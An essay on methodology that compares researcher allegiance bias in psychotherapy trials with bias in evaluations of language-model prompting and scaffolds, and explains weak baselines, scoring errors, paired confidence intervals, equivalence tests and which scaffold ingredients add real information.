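Some reviews have found little or no effect of allegiance. Of the six meta-analyses that measured it in the disclosure study, two found no sign of bias. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* (Schünemann, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) compared humanistic therapies, which emphasise empathy and self-understanding, with other kinds. Allegiance significantly predicted only two of five outcomes, and the paper concluded that there was no clear evidence of an effect. But its estimates for symptoms look much like allegiance bias. At the end of treatment, humanistic therapies trailed by 0.32 standard deviations in trials whose researchers favoured the rival and by 0.13 in the others. At follow-up, the figures were 0.37 and 0.16. The gap between the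 two groups of trials was almost the same size at both points, but it was statistically significant only at follow-up.

Adjusting for allegiance can change a conclusion. In *Allegiance effects in mindfulness-based interventions for psychiatric disorders*, Goldberg and Tucker reanalysed 60 comparisons of mindfulness with other psychological treatments. Mindfulness had an average advantage of 0.13 in effect size, but they found no evidence of an advantage in studies where allegiance was absent or balanced.

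### How the same bias could enter AI papers

An AI researcher can favour a technique without meaning to. If a new debate prompt scores badly on its first run, its inventor will probably look for a bug, reword the prompt and try again, but will be less suspicious of a bad score for the baseline. The inventor is also likely to choose tasks that inspired the technique, and to stop improving it once it wins. Stopping data collection as soon as a difference is significant causes a similar problem. A researcher who tests at five evenly spaced points, and stops at the first significant difference, will find one about 14% of the time when no real difference exists, rather than the intended 5%.

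Companies that sell a scaffold have a further reason to publish the comparisons it wins. The test may also not be independent if one of the models being tested helped to build it. The researcher Gringras disclosed that this happened with a test of scaffold safety.

AI research avoids one source of allegiance bias, which is the preferences of the person delivering the treatment. In *Can Psychotherapists Function as Their Own Controls?*, Falkenström, Markowitz and colleagues (2013) studied trials in which the same therapists delivered more than one treatment. Researcher allegiance predicted the results only where the trial had not controlled for the therapists' own preferences. In AI research, a program delivers the prompts to the model, so the bias has to enter through the design, tuning, scoring or reporting.

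The best measurement of inventors' bias in a computational field comes from *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021), which looked at methods for preparing one kind of genetic data. In the papers that introduced them, new methods beat older ones in 18 of 19 comparisons (95%). When other researchers later compared the same pairs, the newer method won only 64% of the time. New methods therefore tended to be better, but less reliably than their inventors reported. The study counted wins and ignored their size, so we can't use it to work out how many points to subtract from an inventor's result.

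### Weak baselines in machine learning

Weak baselines are common, whatever the motive. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, extracted results from 885 papers on machine learning from networks, such as the bonds in a molecule. In 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one method scored significantly below a result that another paper had already published for it. This figure overstates the problem somewhat, because a paper with many baselines needs only one low score to count, and some of the published scores came from different test procedures. But the gaps were often large. In 38.5% of cases, the better published score would have closed at least half the distance between the method's low score and the best known result.

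The problem also affects research on reasoning in language models. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that Chandak and colleagues tried to replicate seven papers that claimed better reasoning after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. They found no improvement, because the papers had reported much lower scores for the original models than earlier work had. The same source reports that McGreivy and Hakim reviewed 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve certain physics equations faster than standard methods, and found that 60 used weak baselines.

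Even an accurate measurement can mislead if the baseline is naive. *AutoTuneBench* (2026) reports that automatic tuning made one piece of code 10.6 times as fast as a naive starting version, but only 2.03 times as fast as a reasonable baseline. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) found that automatically built simple models matched or beat the published deep learning method on 12 of 36 tasks.

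None of this shows bad faith. In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (2022), three of four new methods did worse under a different study design, but the researchers did not assume that anyone had rigged the original designs. Tuning on the test set, a practice with a bad reputation, can also do less damage than one might expect. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately adjusted models' training settings using the test questions. Scores rose, but often only slightly, and the ranking of the models stayed much the same. However, they treated every model alike, and an inventor who tunes only one side of a comparison can easily change the ranking.

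### The 2024 replication of prompting techniques

Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, retested several well-known prompting findings on six models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They used 750 questions from five benchmarks and checked each question by hand. All six models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

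The largest gap was for the phrase "Let's think step by step". Vaugrante and colleagues report that the average gain was 35.93% in the 2022 study that introduced it, but zero in their own test. With all six models combined, their best result on any benchmark was a gain of 2.78 percentage points, or about 25 extra correct answers out of 900, and this gain was not statistically significant.

Allegiance might explain some of that gap, but newer models could explain most of it. The original study tested GPT-3-era models, before models routinely wrote out their steps unprompted. In the replication, GPT-4o wrote an average of 531 characters when asked the plain question and 931 when told to think step by step, so its baseline already included much of the technique. The two studies also used different questions. To separate these explanations, an independent team would have to run the original prompts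 and questions on both old and new models.

The replicators weren't neutral either, since they hypothesized at the outset that the published gains would not hold up. They also chose the questions themselves, as the original researchers had.

Vaugrante and colleagues' reanalysis of EmotionPrompt, which adds appeals such as "This is very important to my career" to prompts, gives better evidence of biased reporting. EmotionPrompt's inventors advertised a relative improvement of 115% on one group of tasks, but they had tried eleven appeals and focused on the best. Using the inventors' own figures, Vaugrante and colleagues averaged the gain over all eleven and got 4.42% on those tasks and 2.58% across all benchmarks. In the replication, the gain was about 1% and not significant.

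Choosing the best of eleven prompts can produce an apparent gain even when all eleven are equally good. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly, its score on 200 questions has a standard error of 3.2 points. The best of the eleven will then score about 5 points above the true average, if their errors are independent. In practice the prompts are tested on the same questions and share many of the same errors, so the false gain is usually smaller.

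Repeating the question had mixed results. It significantly helped the two Llama 3 models in the replication but none of the other four. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025), which advocates the technique, reports 47 wins and no losses in 70 combinations of model and benchmark. It included a good control, padding the prompt with full stops to the same length, which didn't help. It also included custom tasks on which repetition worked extremely well, taking Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite from 21% to 97% on one of them. But in the shared test of eight techniques by Preet and colleagues, repetition slightly lowered accuracy. The choice of tasks could explain the disagreement as easily as allegiance could.

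A replication can also find a smaller gain when nobody involved invented the technique. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, repeated part of a 2025 study of coding prompts. On the same 195 tasks, GPT-4o solved 42.3% with the plain prompt, compared with 47.7% in the original study. Adding worked examples raised the score by 1.3 points, compared with 3.9 originally. The plain prompt also did worse, so something other than bias towards the examples must have changed, such as the model version or the output limit.

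Newer models do not always benefit less from prompting. Worked examples increased the number of tasks solved by about 10% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 3% with the newer GPT-4o. With the small Qwen models, they reduced it by 5.5% in the older version and increased it by 2.4% in the newer one. Each change amounts to only a few tasks, so these results show that the trend can vary but don't reliably measure its size.

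### Estimating the effect of allegiance

No published study appears to have measured how much allegiance inflates the results of prompting research. A meta-analyst could try to measure this with a regression, which estimates the effect of each feature of a study while holding the others constant. The eight studies below are invented.

| Invented study | Inventors ran it | Budget matched | Reported gain |
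|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | 13 pp |
| 2 | Yes | No | 10 pp |
| 3 | Yes | No | 7 pp |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | 4 pp |
| 5 | No | No | 7 pp |
| 6 | No | Yes | 4 pp |
| 7 | No | Yes | 1 pp |
| 8 | No | Yes | −2 pp |

The inventors' studies report an average gain of 8.5 points and the independent ones 2.5, a difference of 6. But the inventors matched the budget in only one of their four studies, while the independent teams did so in three of theirs. Let A be 1 if the inventors ran the study and 0 otherwise, and let M be 1 if the budgets matched. The line that best fits the data is

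gain = 7 + 3A − 6M

Inventors' studies report gains 6 points larger than independent studies do, or 3 points larger after controlling for budget matching. Matching the budget lowers the gain by 6 points, so an independent study would be expected to find a gain of 7 points without matching and 1 point with it.

With only eight studies, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of allegiance runs from −2.6 to 8.6 points, so the data fit both no effect and a large one. More studies would narrow the interval but wouldn't prove that allegiance caused the difference. Inventors may choose tasks where their technique really does work better. Independent teams also tend to test it later, on newer models. If every original study used old models and every replication used new ones, no regression could separate the effect of allegiance from that of the model.

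The adjustment may also remove too much. If inventors skip budget matching because they favour their own technique, allegiance raises the score partly through unmatched budgets, and its full effect is closer to 6 points than to 3.

A better approach would be to copy the design of Buchka and colleagues. A paper that introduces a third technique often compares two older ones, and its authors have little reason to favor either. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) suggests collecting such comparisons. For prompting, a reviewer could check how often debate outperforms self-consistency in papers by debate's inventors and in papers about a third technique, including only studies that used the same models.

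### Reducing the bias

The simplest correction is to tune the baseline and the new method equally. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) recommends giving both the same attention, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that researchers should state their tuning budget. For prompts, that could mean revising each technique's prompt 30 times on practice questions, then testing it once on new questions. Copying a baseline's score from an earlier paper does not replace this tuning. *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality* (2025) found that one popular set of published scores was so low that researchers could have beaten it without any new idea.

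Giving each technique the same number of revisions doesn't guarantee that each is revised with equal skill, since inventors know their own technique best. Rival teams can solve this by designing the test together. *Allegiance Bias and Therapist Effects* (Wilson, Wilfley and colleagues, 2011) describes a trial of three treatments for binge eating disorder, run jointly by investigators who favoured different ones. The relative results of the treatments did not vary significantly between sites. A test of debate could work the same way. Supporters of debate would tune the debate, supporters of self-consistency would tune the vote, and both teams would agree beforehand on the models, the budget and what counts as a win.

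Graders should not know which technique produced an answer. Removing the labels isn't always enough, because an answer that mentions "the other agents" obviously came from a debate. Someone would have to delete such clues or have the model restate its final answer in a standard form.

Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis, the tasks and the planned analysis before collecting the data. It prevents researchers from quietly dropping the tasks on which their technique did worse. But cheating is easier in AI than in medicine, because a researcher can run a benchmark in an afternoon and register the plan the next day. The safest arrangement is for someone else to withhold the test questions until the researcher has registered the plan and submitted the final prompts.

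Independent replication catches problems that the other corrections miss, such as an unlucky choice of tasks. The replicators should run the original package on the original models if those are still available, then on current ones. They should also state their expectations, since a team that hopes to debunk a technique may put too little effort into making it work.

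## Scoring the answers and reading the statistics

Even when neutral researchers run a fair comparison, scoring or statistical errors can lead to the wrong result. A program or another model has to decide which answers are right, and someone has to judge whether the difference in scores is more than chance.

### How scoring can create an effect

Most benchmarks use a program that searches the model's output for its final answer. In ReasonLab, the shared test of eight techniques, Preet and colleagues told models to give answers in a fixed format, and their program took the last answer it found. One technique, Self-Analogical, also has the model give the answers to its three practice problems in that format. A response that follows the instructions therefore contains four answers, and only the last is for the real question.

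When Preet and colleagues scored the first answer instead, Self-Analogical's accuracy fell from 52.96% to 22.50% in models without built-in reasoning. The other techniques changed by only 0.10 points on average. Self-Analogical would have dropped from first place to last, even though the models' responses were the same.

This mistake is easy to make because taking the first answer works well for the other seven techniques. It is also easy to catch, because 95.4% of Self-Analogical responses contained more than one answer, compared with 1.34% of the others. Researchers should count the answers in each response and read a few responses from every technique. ReasonLab's program also asked the model again, up to three times in total, if it found no usable answer. This gives extra attempts to techniques that often break the format, so researchers should report how often each technique needed them.

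When questions have no single right answer, researchers often use other models as judges. In *Humains-Junior*, Yaron, Bystritsky and Yaron (2025) compared GPT-4o with their own small model, also called Humains-Junior. The small model used a prompt, called a scaffold, that made it analyse the question and a supplied document before answering. Three models judged whether the answers to 500 questions were faithful to the documents.

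| Judge | GPT-4o | Humains-Junior | GPT-4o's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 87.8% | 75.2% | +12.6 pp |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 77.6% | −8.6 pp |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.8% | 65.4% | −1.6 pp |
| Average | 73.5% | 72.7% | +0.8 pp |

Yaron and colleagues argue that the judges' biases cancel out, which supports using a panel. But the cancellation could be luck. Humains-Junior would lead by 5.1 points without Claude as a judge and trail by 5.5 without GPT-4o. People would have to grade a sample of the answers to find out which judge was right.

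### How often the model has to be right

Researchers who ask a model the same question repeatedly also have to decide what counts as success. In the Wharton School's *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 198 hard science questions, asking each question 100 times with each of four prompts. The standard prompt told the model how to format its answer, and the second left that instruction out. The other two opened with "Please answer the following question" and "I order you to answer the following question".

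Depending on the threshold, a question counted as passed if the model got it right in all 100 attempts, at least 90, or at least 51. The table shows the difference in the share of questions passed.

| Model and required success rate | Format instruction minus none | "Please" minus "I order" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 100% | +12.1 pp | −1.5 pp |
| GPT-4o-mini, 90% | +10.1 pp | −0.5 pp |
| GPT-4o-mini, 51% | −1.5 pp | +6.6 pp |
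| GPT-4o, 100% | +8.6 pp | 0.0 pp |
| GPT-4o, 90% | +5.6 pp | −3.5 pp |
| GPT-4o, 51% | +1.5 pp | −4.0 pp |

With GPT-4o-mini, the standard prompt gains 12 points if the model must be right every time, and nothing if a majority is enough. This can happen when a prompt makes a model more consistent without helping it solve more questions. Suppose a model answers each question 100 times. With one prompt, each answer has a 95% chance of being right. With another, the model is always right on 80% of questions and always wrong on the rest, so it scores 80% under either rule. The first prompt scores 100% if a majority is enough, but only about 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰) if all 100 answers must be right.

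The right measure depends on the use. Average accuracy suits someone who asks once, the 51% threshold suits someone who takes a majority vote, and the 100% threshold suits someone who can't tolerate mistakes. Researchers should choose the measure before they see the scores.

Two conclusions in Meincke and colleagues' report need some caution. They credit the format instruction for the gain. But the polite and commanding prompts, as described, changed only the opening line, and they also did much worse than the standard prompt at the 100% threshold. The opening line may therefore matter as much as the format instruction. They also say that neither model significantly beat random guessing at that threshold, but they assumed a guesser would pass 25% of the questions. That assumes the guesser picks one answer per question and repeats it all 100 times, whereas someone who guessed afresh each time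 would almost never pass.

### Comparing answers question by question

Since each question can serve as its own control, researchers should compare two techniques question by question, which removes much of the noise from some questions being harder than others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula. For answers that are simply right or wrong, let b be the share of questions that only the technique gets right and c the share that only the baseline gets right. Then

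difference = b − c

standard error = √[(b + c − (b − c)²) ÷ n]

where n is the number of questions. The 95% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

Suppose the two methods disagree on 10% of 100 questions. If the difference is close to zero, the standard error is √(0.10 ÷ 100), or 3.2 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is about ±6 points. A technique that wins six of the ten disagreements is 2 points ahead, with an interval from −4 to +8. Even if it wins eight of the ten, the exact p-value is 0.11.

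The same formula gives the number of questions needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 pp at the usual 5% significance level,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 − 0.02²) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,950

Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many questions. Many prompting studies are therefore too small to detect the differences they discuss. Many dismantling studies of therapy had the same problem.

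The 10% figure is also optimistic for hard questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is a model's accuracy. This is about 10% at 89% accuracy but 21% at 70%, where detecting the same 2 pp difference would take about 4,100 questions. The pattern may not hold for two prompts given to one model, so a researcher should measure the prompts' disagreement rate in a pilot.

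### Repeated runs and related questions

Part of the noise comes from which questions are in the benchmark, and part from the model's varying answers to each one. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces only the second part. Wang found that the second part is usually larger, so averaging is worthwhile. On a coding benchmark with 164 questions, Wang estimates that if researchers ignore the pairing, two typical models must differ by 12 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing and averaging together lower it to between 2 and 4.

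Some researchers instead lower the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Miller advises against this just to reduce noise, because it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the differences between questions. A lower temperature may not remove the randomness either, since the models that Meincke and colleagues tested still gave varying answers at a temperature of zero.

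A hundred answers to one question give less information than one answer to each of a hundred questions. The same problem, called clustering, arises when questions share a passage or are translations of one another. Miller examined a benchmark of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages. The correct standard error was 1.88 times the one calculated by treating all the questions as independent, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much information as 700 independent ones. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the ratio was 3.05. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing which found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Correct confidence intervals would then be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as the published ones.

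Clustering also affects ReasonLab. In their significance tests, Preet and colleagues treated 80 combinations of model and dataset as independent, but these came from only eight models and ten datasets, so their p-values below one in a million are probably too small. The reasoning triggers still beat the direct prompt in 55 to 64 of the 80 combinations, so the benefit is unlikely to be due to chance.

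### Many comparisons

Comparing every pair of eight techniques takes 28 tests. If all eight were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95²⁸, or 76%. The tests share data, so the real figure is lower, but it is still far above 5%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 28 tests, only p-values below 0.0018 count as significant, and detecting a 2 pp difference in the earlier example takes about 3,900 questions instead of 1,950. Naming one main comparison in advance requires fewer questions.

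In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) tested six models on the same 1,497 questions and concluded that claims about which model ranks higher need both pairing and a correction of this kind.

After the correction, one of the Wharton results is no longer significant. "Please" beat "I order" by 6.6 points in one of the six rows above, with p = 0.006, but Meincke and colleagues made 36 comparisons between prompts, which lowers the threshold to 0.0014.

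Wording can matter a lot for a particular question. For GPT-4o, "Please" raised the success rate by 61 points on one question and lowered it by 63 on another. Meincke and colleagues list the ten largest differences in each direction without correcting for having searched 198 questions, but 17 of the 20 remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. The effects mostly cancel out across questions, and nobody knows in advance which questions politeness will help.

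### A difference, equivalence or too little data

When a difference isn't significant, the two methods may be equivalent or there may be too little data to tell. To tell which, researchers need a margin, the largest difference too small to matter. The table uses a margin of 2 percentage points and invented results for two methods that disagree on 10% of questions.

| Questions | Observed difference | 95% interval | Verdict |
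|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +2.0 pp | −4.2 to +8.2 | Too little data |
| 2,200 | +3.0 pp | +1.7 to +4.3 | A difference |
| 2,200 | +0.2 pp | −1.1 to +1.5 | Equivalence |
| 20,000 | +0.8 pp | +0.4 to +1.2 | A real difference, but too small to matter |

The usual test for equivalence is the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST). One test asks whether the data rule out a difference as low as minus the margin, and the other whether they rule out one as high as plus the margin. Both must succeed at the 5% level:

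(difference + margin) ÷ standard error > 1.645

(margin − difference) ÷ standard error > 1.645

This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

Yaron and colleagues used two one-sided tests (TOST) to compare Humains-Junior with GPT-4o. The difference was 0.8 points, with a standard error of 2.0. With a margin of 5 points, the test statistics are 2.9 and 2.1, so both tests succeed. With a margin of 3 points, they are 1.9 and 1.1, so the second test fails. The models are therefore equivalent within 5 points, at least with these three judges, but the data are insufficient to show equivalence within 3.

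Yaron and colleagues justify the 5-point margin partly by how much scores on this benchmark vary between measurements. This is a poor reason, because it makes equivalence easier to claim when the measurements are worse. The margin should be the smallest difference that would change a decision. For example, a company might decide that a technique needing nine calls per question is worth paying for only if it adds at least 2 points. It also helps to count errors, since a model that falls from 90% to 88% correct makes 20% more mistakes.

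Showing equivalence takes at least as much data as finding a difference. If the true difference is zero and the methods disagree on 10% of questions, an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 2 pp requires

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 0.10 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 2,140

The 1.28 replaces 0.84 because either test can fail, so each may have only a 10% chance of failing. If one method is really 1 pp better, it takes about 6,200 questions to show that the difference is below 2 pp.

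### An effect that changes sign

*Humains-Junior* also shows how misleading small samples can be. Yaron and colleagues tested their scaffold on GPT-4o-mini, without extra training, using the first 10, 20, 50 and 100 questions of the benchmark. They give no error bars, so the last column gives estimates, which assume that this comparison is as noisy per question as the one between GPT-4o and Humains-Junior.

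| Questions | Without scaffold | With scaffold | Apparent effect | Rough 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70.0% | 73.3% | +3.3 pp | ±28 pp |
| 20 | 73.3% | 66.7% | −6.6 pp | ±20 pp |
| 50 | 57.3% | 67.3% | +10.0 pp | ±12 pp |
| 100 | 67.3% | 62.3% | −5.0 pp | ±9 pp |

The effect changes sign every time the sample grows, and a researcher who had stopped at 50 questions could have reported a 10-point gain. All four results are compatible with no effect, so there is too little data to draw a conclusion. Yaron and colleagues nevertheless describe the last result as "severe degradation" and conclude that small models can't follow the scaffold without training. Another section of the paper gives a different figure for the effect at 100 questions, +1.0 points.

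The margins of error for the smallest samples are unreliable. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn that the usual formulas do not adequately measure uncertainty on small benchmarks and advise against using them with fewer than a few hundred questions.

Yaron and colleagues make the same mistake in a larger test. On 500 questions, the scaffold raised the score of another small model, Phi-3.5, by 3.5 points (p = 0.08), which they take as evidence that the scaffold alone doesn't help. But the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.4 to +7.4 points, which includes very useful gains. Their main result is much firmer, since the scaffold and extra training together raised Phi-3.5's score by 17.7 points, far more than chance could explain.

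### Current guidance on error bars

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments until March 2026 on a draft guide for testing language models, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to the trade publication Executive Gov, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors.

NIST's *New Report*, which summarises a second document from February 2026, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all similar questions. Accuracy on all similar questions has wider error bars, because a different set of questions might have given a different result. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without good evidence that they differ on similar questions. Claims that a prompting technique improves reasoning are nearly always about accuracy on all similar questions.

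Many researchers still report no uncertainty. The blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* cites a finding that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test. It also criticizes AI companies for often publishing error bars without labelling them. The label matters because a 95% interval is about twice as long as a bar showing one standard error on each side.

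Readers also can't judge a paired comparison by checking whether two error bars overlap. Suppose two methods score 89% and 91% on the same 2,000 questions and disagree on 10% of them. Their separate 95% intervals overlap, at 87.6 to 90.4 and 89.7 to 92.3. But the interval for the difference runs from 0.6 to 3.4 points, so the second method is significantly better. Papers should report the interval for the difference.

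### Fixing the choices in advance or trying them all

Preregistration can stop researchers from choosing the scoring rule that favors their technique. Besides the hypothesis and the tasks, the plan should state how the scoring program finds the answer in the model's output, what happens to blank answers, how many times the model answers each question, and when data collection stops. It should also name the main comparison and the equivalence margin.

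*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) distinguishes optimising a prompt for one situation from testing a falsifiable claim about how prompts affect models. Only testing a claim needs a fixed plan. A researcher can try hundreds of prompts without one, then register a plan and test the best prompt on new questions. If the researcher later finds a mistake in the plan, such as a token limit that cuts answers off, they should correct it and report the results with and without the correction.

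Researchers can also test the scoring before they use it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a check that compares two samples from the same model, where no real difference exists. For prompts, researchers would run the same prompt under two names. If they find significant differences much more often than 5% of the time, the analysis is flawed.

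When several ways of scoring the answers are equally reasonable, a specification curve shows how much the result depends on which one is used. The researcher lists the reasonable options for each scoring decision, calculates the technique's effect under every combination, and plots the effects from smallest to largest, marking which options produced each one.

The Wharton results give a small example, with six combinations of model and threshold. From lowest to highest, the effects of the format instruction are −1.5, +1.5, +5.6, +8.6, +10.1 and +12.1 points. Five of the six are positive, and the two lowest both come from the 51% threshold, so the benefit depends mainly on how consistent the model has to be. The effects of "Please" relative to "I order" are −4.0, −3.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.0 and +6.6 points. The whole curve gives little reason to think that politeness helps, but a paper that reported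 only the +6.6 would give the impression that it does.

The points on a curve come from the same answers, so five positive results out of six are not five independent confirmations. To test the whole curve, the researcher can randomly decide, for each question, whether to swap the two prompts' results, then recalculate every point, and repeat this thousands of times. If the swapped data often produce a median effect as large as the observed one, the observed effect could easily be due to chance.

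A specification curve should include only choices that someone could defend. Reading Self-Analogical's first answer instead of its last is an error, and including it would make the technique look less reliable than it is. The curve takes little work for prompts, because a researcher who has saved the models' outputs can rescore them without running the models again.

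## Finding where specific techniques do help

Most of the evidence so far favours common factors, but some packages contain an ingredient that nothing else in them can replace. These packages are the best argument against applying the Dodo bird verdict to every technique.

### Exposure therapy

Psychotherapy's best candidate for a specific ingredient is exposure, a treatment for phobias and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) in which patients face what they fear in steps. Someone who fears dogs might look at photographs, then watch a dog across the road, then stroke one. People with OCD repeat rituals to relieve distressing thoughts, so the therapist also asks them to skip the ritual, for example by touching a door handle and not washing their hands afterwards. In theory, patients improve because they learn that the disaster they expect doesn't happen, or that the fear fades without the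 ritual.

In several small trials, patients with OCD improved much more with exposure than with relaxation training or general anxiety management. All the patients had a therapist's attention, so attention alone can't explain the difference. Systematic desensitization, which combines gradual exposure with relaxation, also had the largest average effect in Smith and Glass's 1977 review.

Defenders of common factors reply that relaxation is a weak comparison. The verdict only covers treatments that their therapists believe in, and few therapists expect relaxation to cure OCD, which patients may sense. Cognitive therapy is a stronger comparison and does about as well as exposure. But cognitive therapists usually ask patients to test their fears in real life, which is a form of exposure. Even Freud advised analysts in 1919 to get patients with phobias to go out and face what they feared. Exposure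 may therefore be a common factor among treatments for anxiety.

According to this reply, schools of therapy work equally well even though some of their ingredients matter more than others. If every successful treatment for phobias includes exposure, a treatment without it would probably do worse.

### Rewording a request or supplying what is missing

Exposure therapy gives patients evidence that they can't get from conversation alone. Some scaffolds likewise give a model something it lacks, and these are the most likely to have specific effects.

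An instruction such as "think carefully" adds no information about the task. It can only change how the model uses the information it already has, and a different instruction, a longer answer or a few more samples may have the same effect. A tool can give the model new information. For example, if a railway changed its timetable last week, a model without internet access can't find out when tomorrow's train leaves by sampling more answers, and a majority vote among those answers will probably give the old time.

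Running tests can also work better than voting. Suppose a model writes a correct program 30% of the time and makes five independent attempts. If a reliable test can recognise a correct program, the scaffold succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. A vote that needs three of the five programs to be right succeeds only 16% of the time. Users get this advantage only if they will have such a test too.

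The table lists the ingredients a scaffold can add, each with a control that would isolate it. The controls are suggestions based on the placebo designs described earlier.

| Ingredient | What the model lacks without it | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| A tool, such as a calculator | Reliable arithmetic | The same calls, returning results for another problem |
| Memory | A record of earlier steps | Equally long notes from another task |
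| Test execution | Knowledge of whether its program works | The same number of attempts, with another program's test results |
| Retrieved facts | Recent or obscure information | Equally long documents on another subject |
| Task knowledge | The procedure for this kind of task | An equally long worked example of another procedure |

Supplying information doesn't guarantee that the model can use it. In İşcan's self-repair study, small models did no better with real error reports than with sham ones.

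Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) report that task knowledge had a large effect in *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis*. Their agent used Llama 3.3 70B to calculate the forces on beams by writing code for OpenSeesPy, an engineering program. They removed parts of the prompt one at a time and ran each version 500 times on each of three problems.

| Prompt | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
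|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 100% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| No chain-of-thought | 100% | 99.8% | 78.4% |
| No rules about required code | 93.6% | 97.0% | 55.6% |
| No examples of individual functions | 2.6% | 29.6% | 62.3% |
| No complete worked example | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without the complete example, the model left out sections of code or put them in the wrong order, and the agent never succeeded. The chain-of-thought instructions made no difference on two of the three problems, since a generic instruction to reason clearly could not replace knowledge of how to use this program.

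The drop to 0% shows how much this particular agent depends on the example, not that the example adds 100 points to what the model can do. On simpler beams with a support at each end, the same model averaged between 73% and 94% when it answered directly, without writing code. The agent may depend partly on the example's code layout rather than its engineering knowledge, and a worked example for a different program could test this. All 500 runs used the same problem, so the study shows that such an example can be essential but not how often it is.

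The ingredient that helps can vary by task. In *ASK in the Dark*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) had small language models advise a game-playing program that could see only part of each game. In a four-room maze, adding a map and a record of past moves left the success rate at 55%, but letting the model reason briefly as well raised it to 70%. In a game with a locked door, a record of past moves raised the smaller model's success rate from 89% to 94%, and reasoning added nothing. With 100 games per test, the five extra wins could easily be chance. The larger gain in the maze may depend on the map, because Monteiro and colleagues didn't test reasoning without it.

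### Scaffolds built by stronger models

In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (August 2026), Qian, Zhao and colleagues tested whether a strong model could pass on its knowledge of a task to a weaker one by building a scaffold for it. The weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, had to answer 3,900 questions about what people in short stories believe or want, such as where Anna will look for her keys if Ben moved them while she was out. Each strong model that built a scaffold received 195 questions with answers to test it on, and could use any prompts, code or checks.

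| Setup | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini without a scaffold | 48.8% |
| The larger GPT-5.4 without a scaffold | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini with scaffolds it built itself | 65.6% and 70.6% on two coding platforms |
| GPT-5.4-mini, average of all 57 scaffolds | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini with the best of these scaffolds, built by GPT-5.5 | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini with a scaffold designed by people | 93.9% |

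The self-built scaffolds, which serve as a control, raised accuracy by 17 to 22 percentage points. Most of the average gain of 27.5 points therefore came from having a scaffold for these particular questions, which any builder could develop using the sample answers, and did not require a stronger builder. Strong builders still added a lot, since the scaffolds by GPT-5.5 averaged 87.5%.

The gains are real, but it would be fairer to credit them to the strong model writing a good program for this quiz than to better reasoning by GPT-5.4-mini. In the best run, ordinary code answered 86% of the questions without calling GPT-5.4-mini. In a run built by Claude Opus 4.7, code answered nearly all of them and scored 87.9%. On one of the four sets of questions, builders found that the answer usually followed from whether a character had seen a change, which a program can check. Such a program is useful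 to anyone with many similar questions, but it is little evidence of how the scaffold would do on a different task. Running the code alone, with guesses for the remaining questions, would show how much GPT-5.4-mini contributed.

Qian and colleagues also compared scaffolds with and without each technique. Scaffolds with logic for handling negative questions scored 9.0 points higher than those without it, and scaffolds with code that extracted the story's facts scored 5.5 points higher. Scores with and without forced chain-of-thought differed by only 0.7 points, and scaffolds with an extra verification step scored 9.7 points lower.

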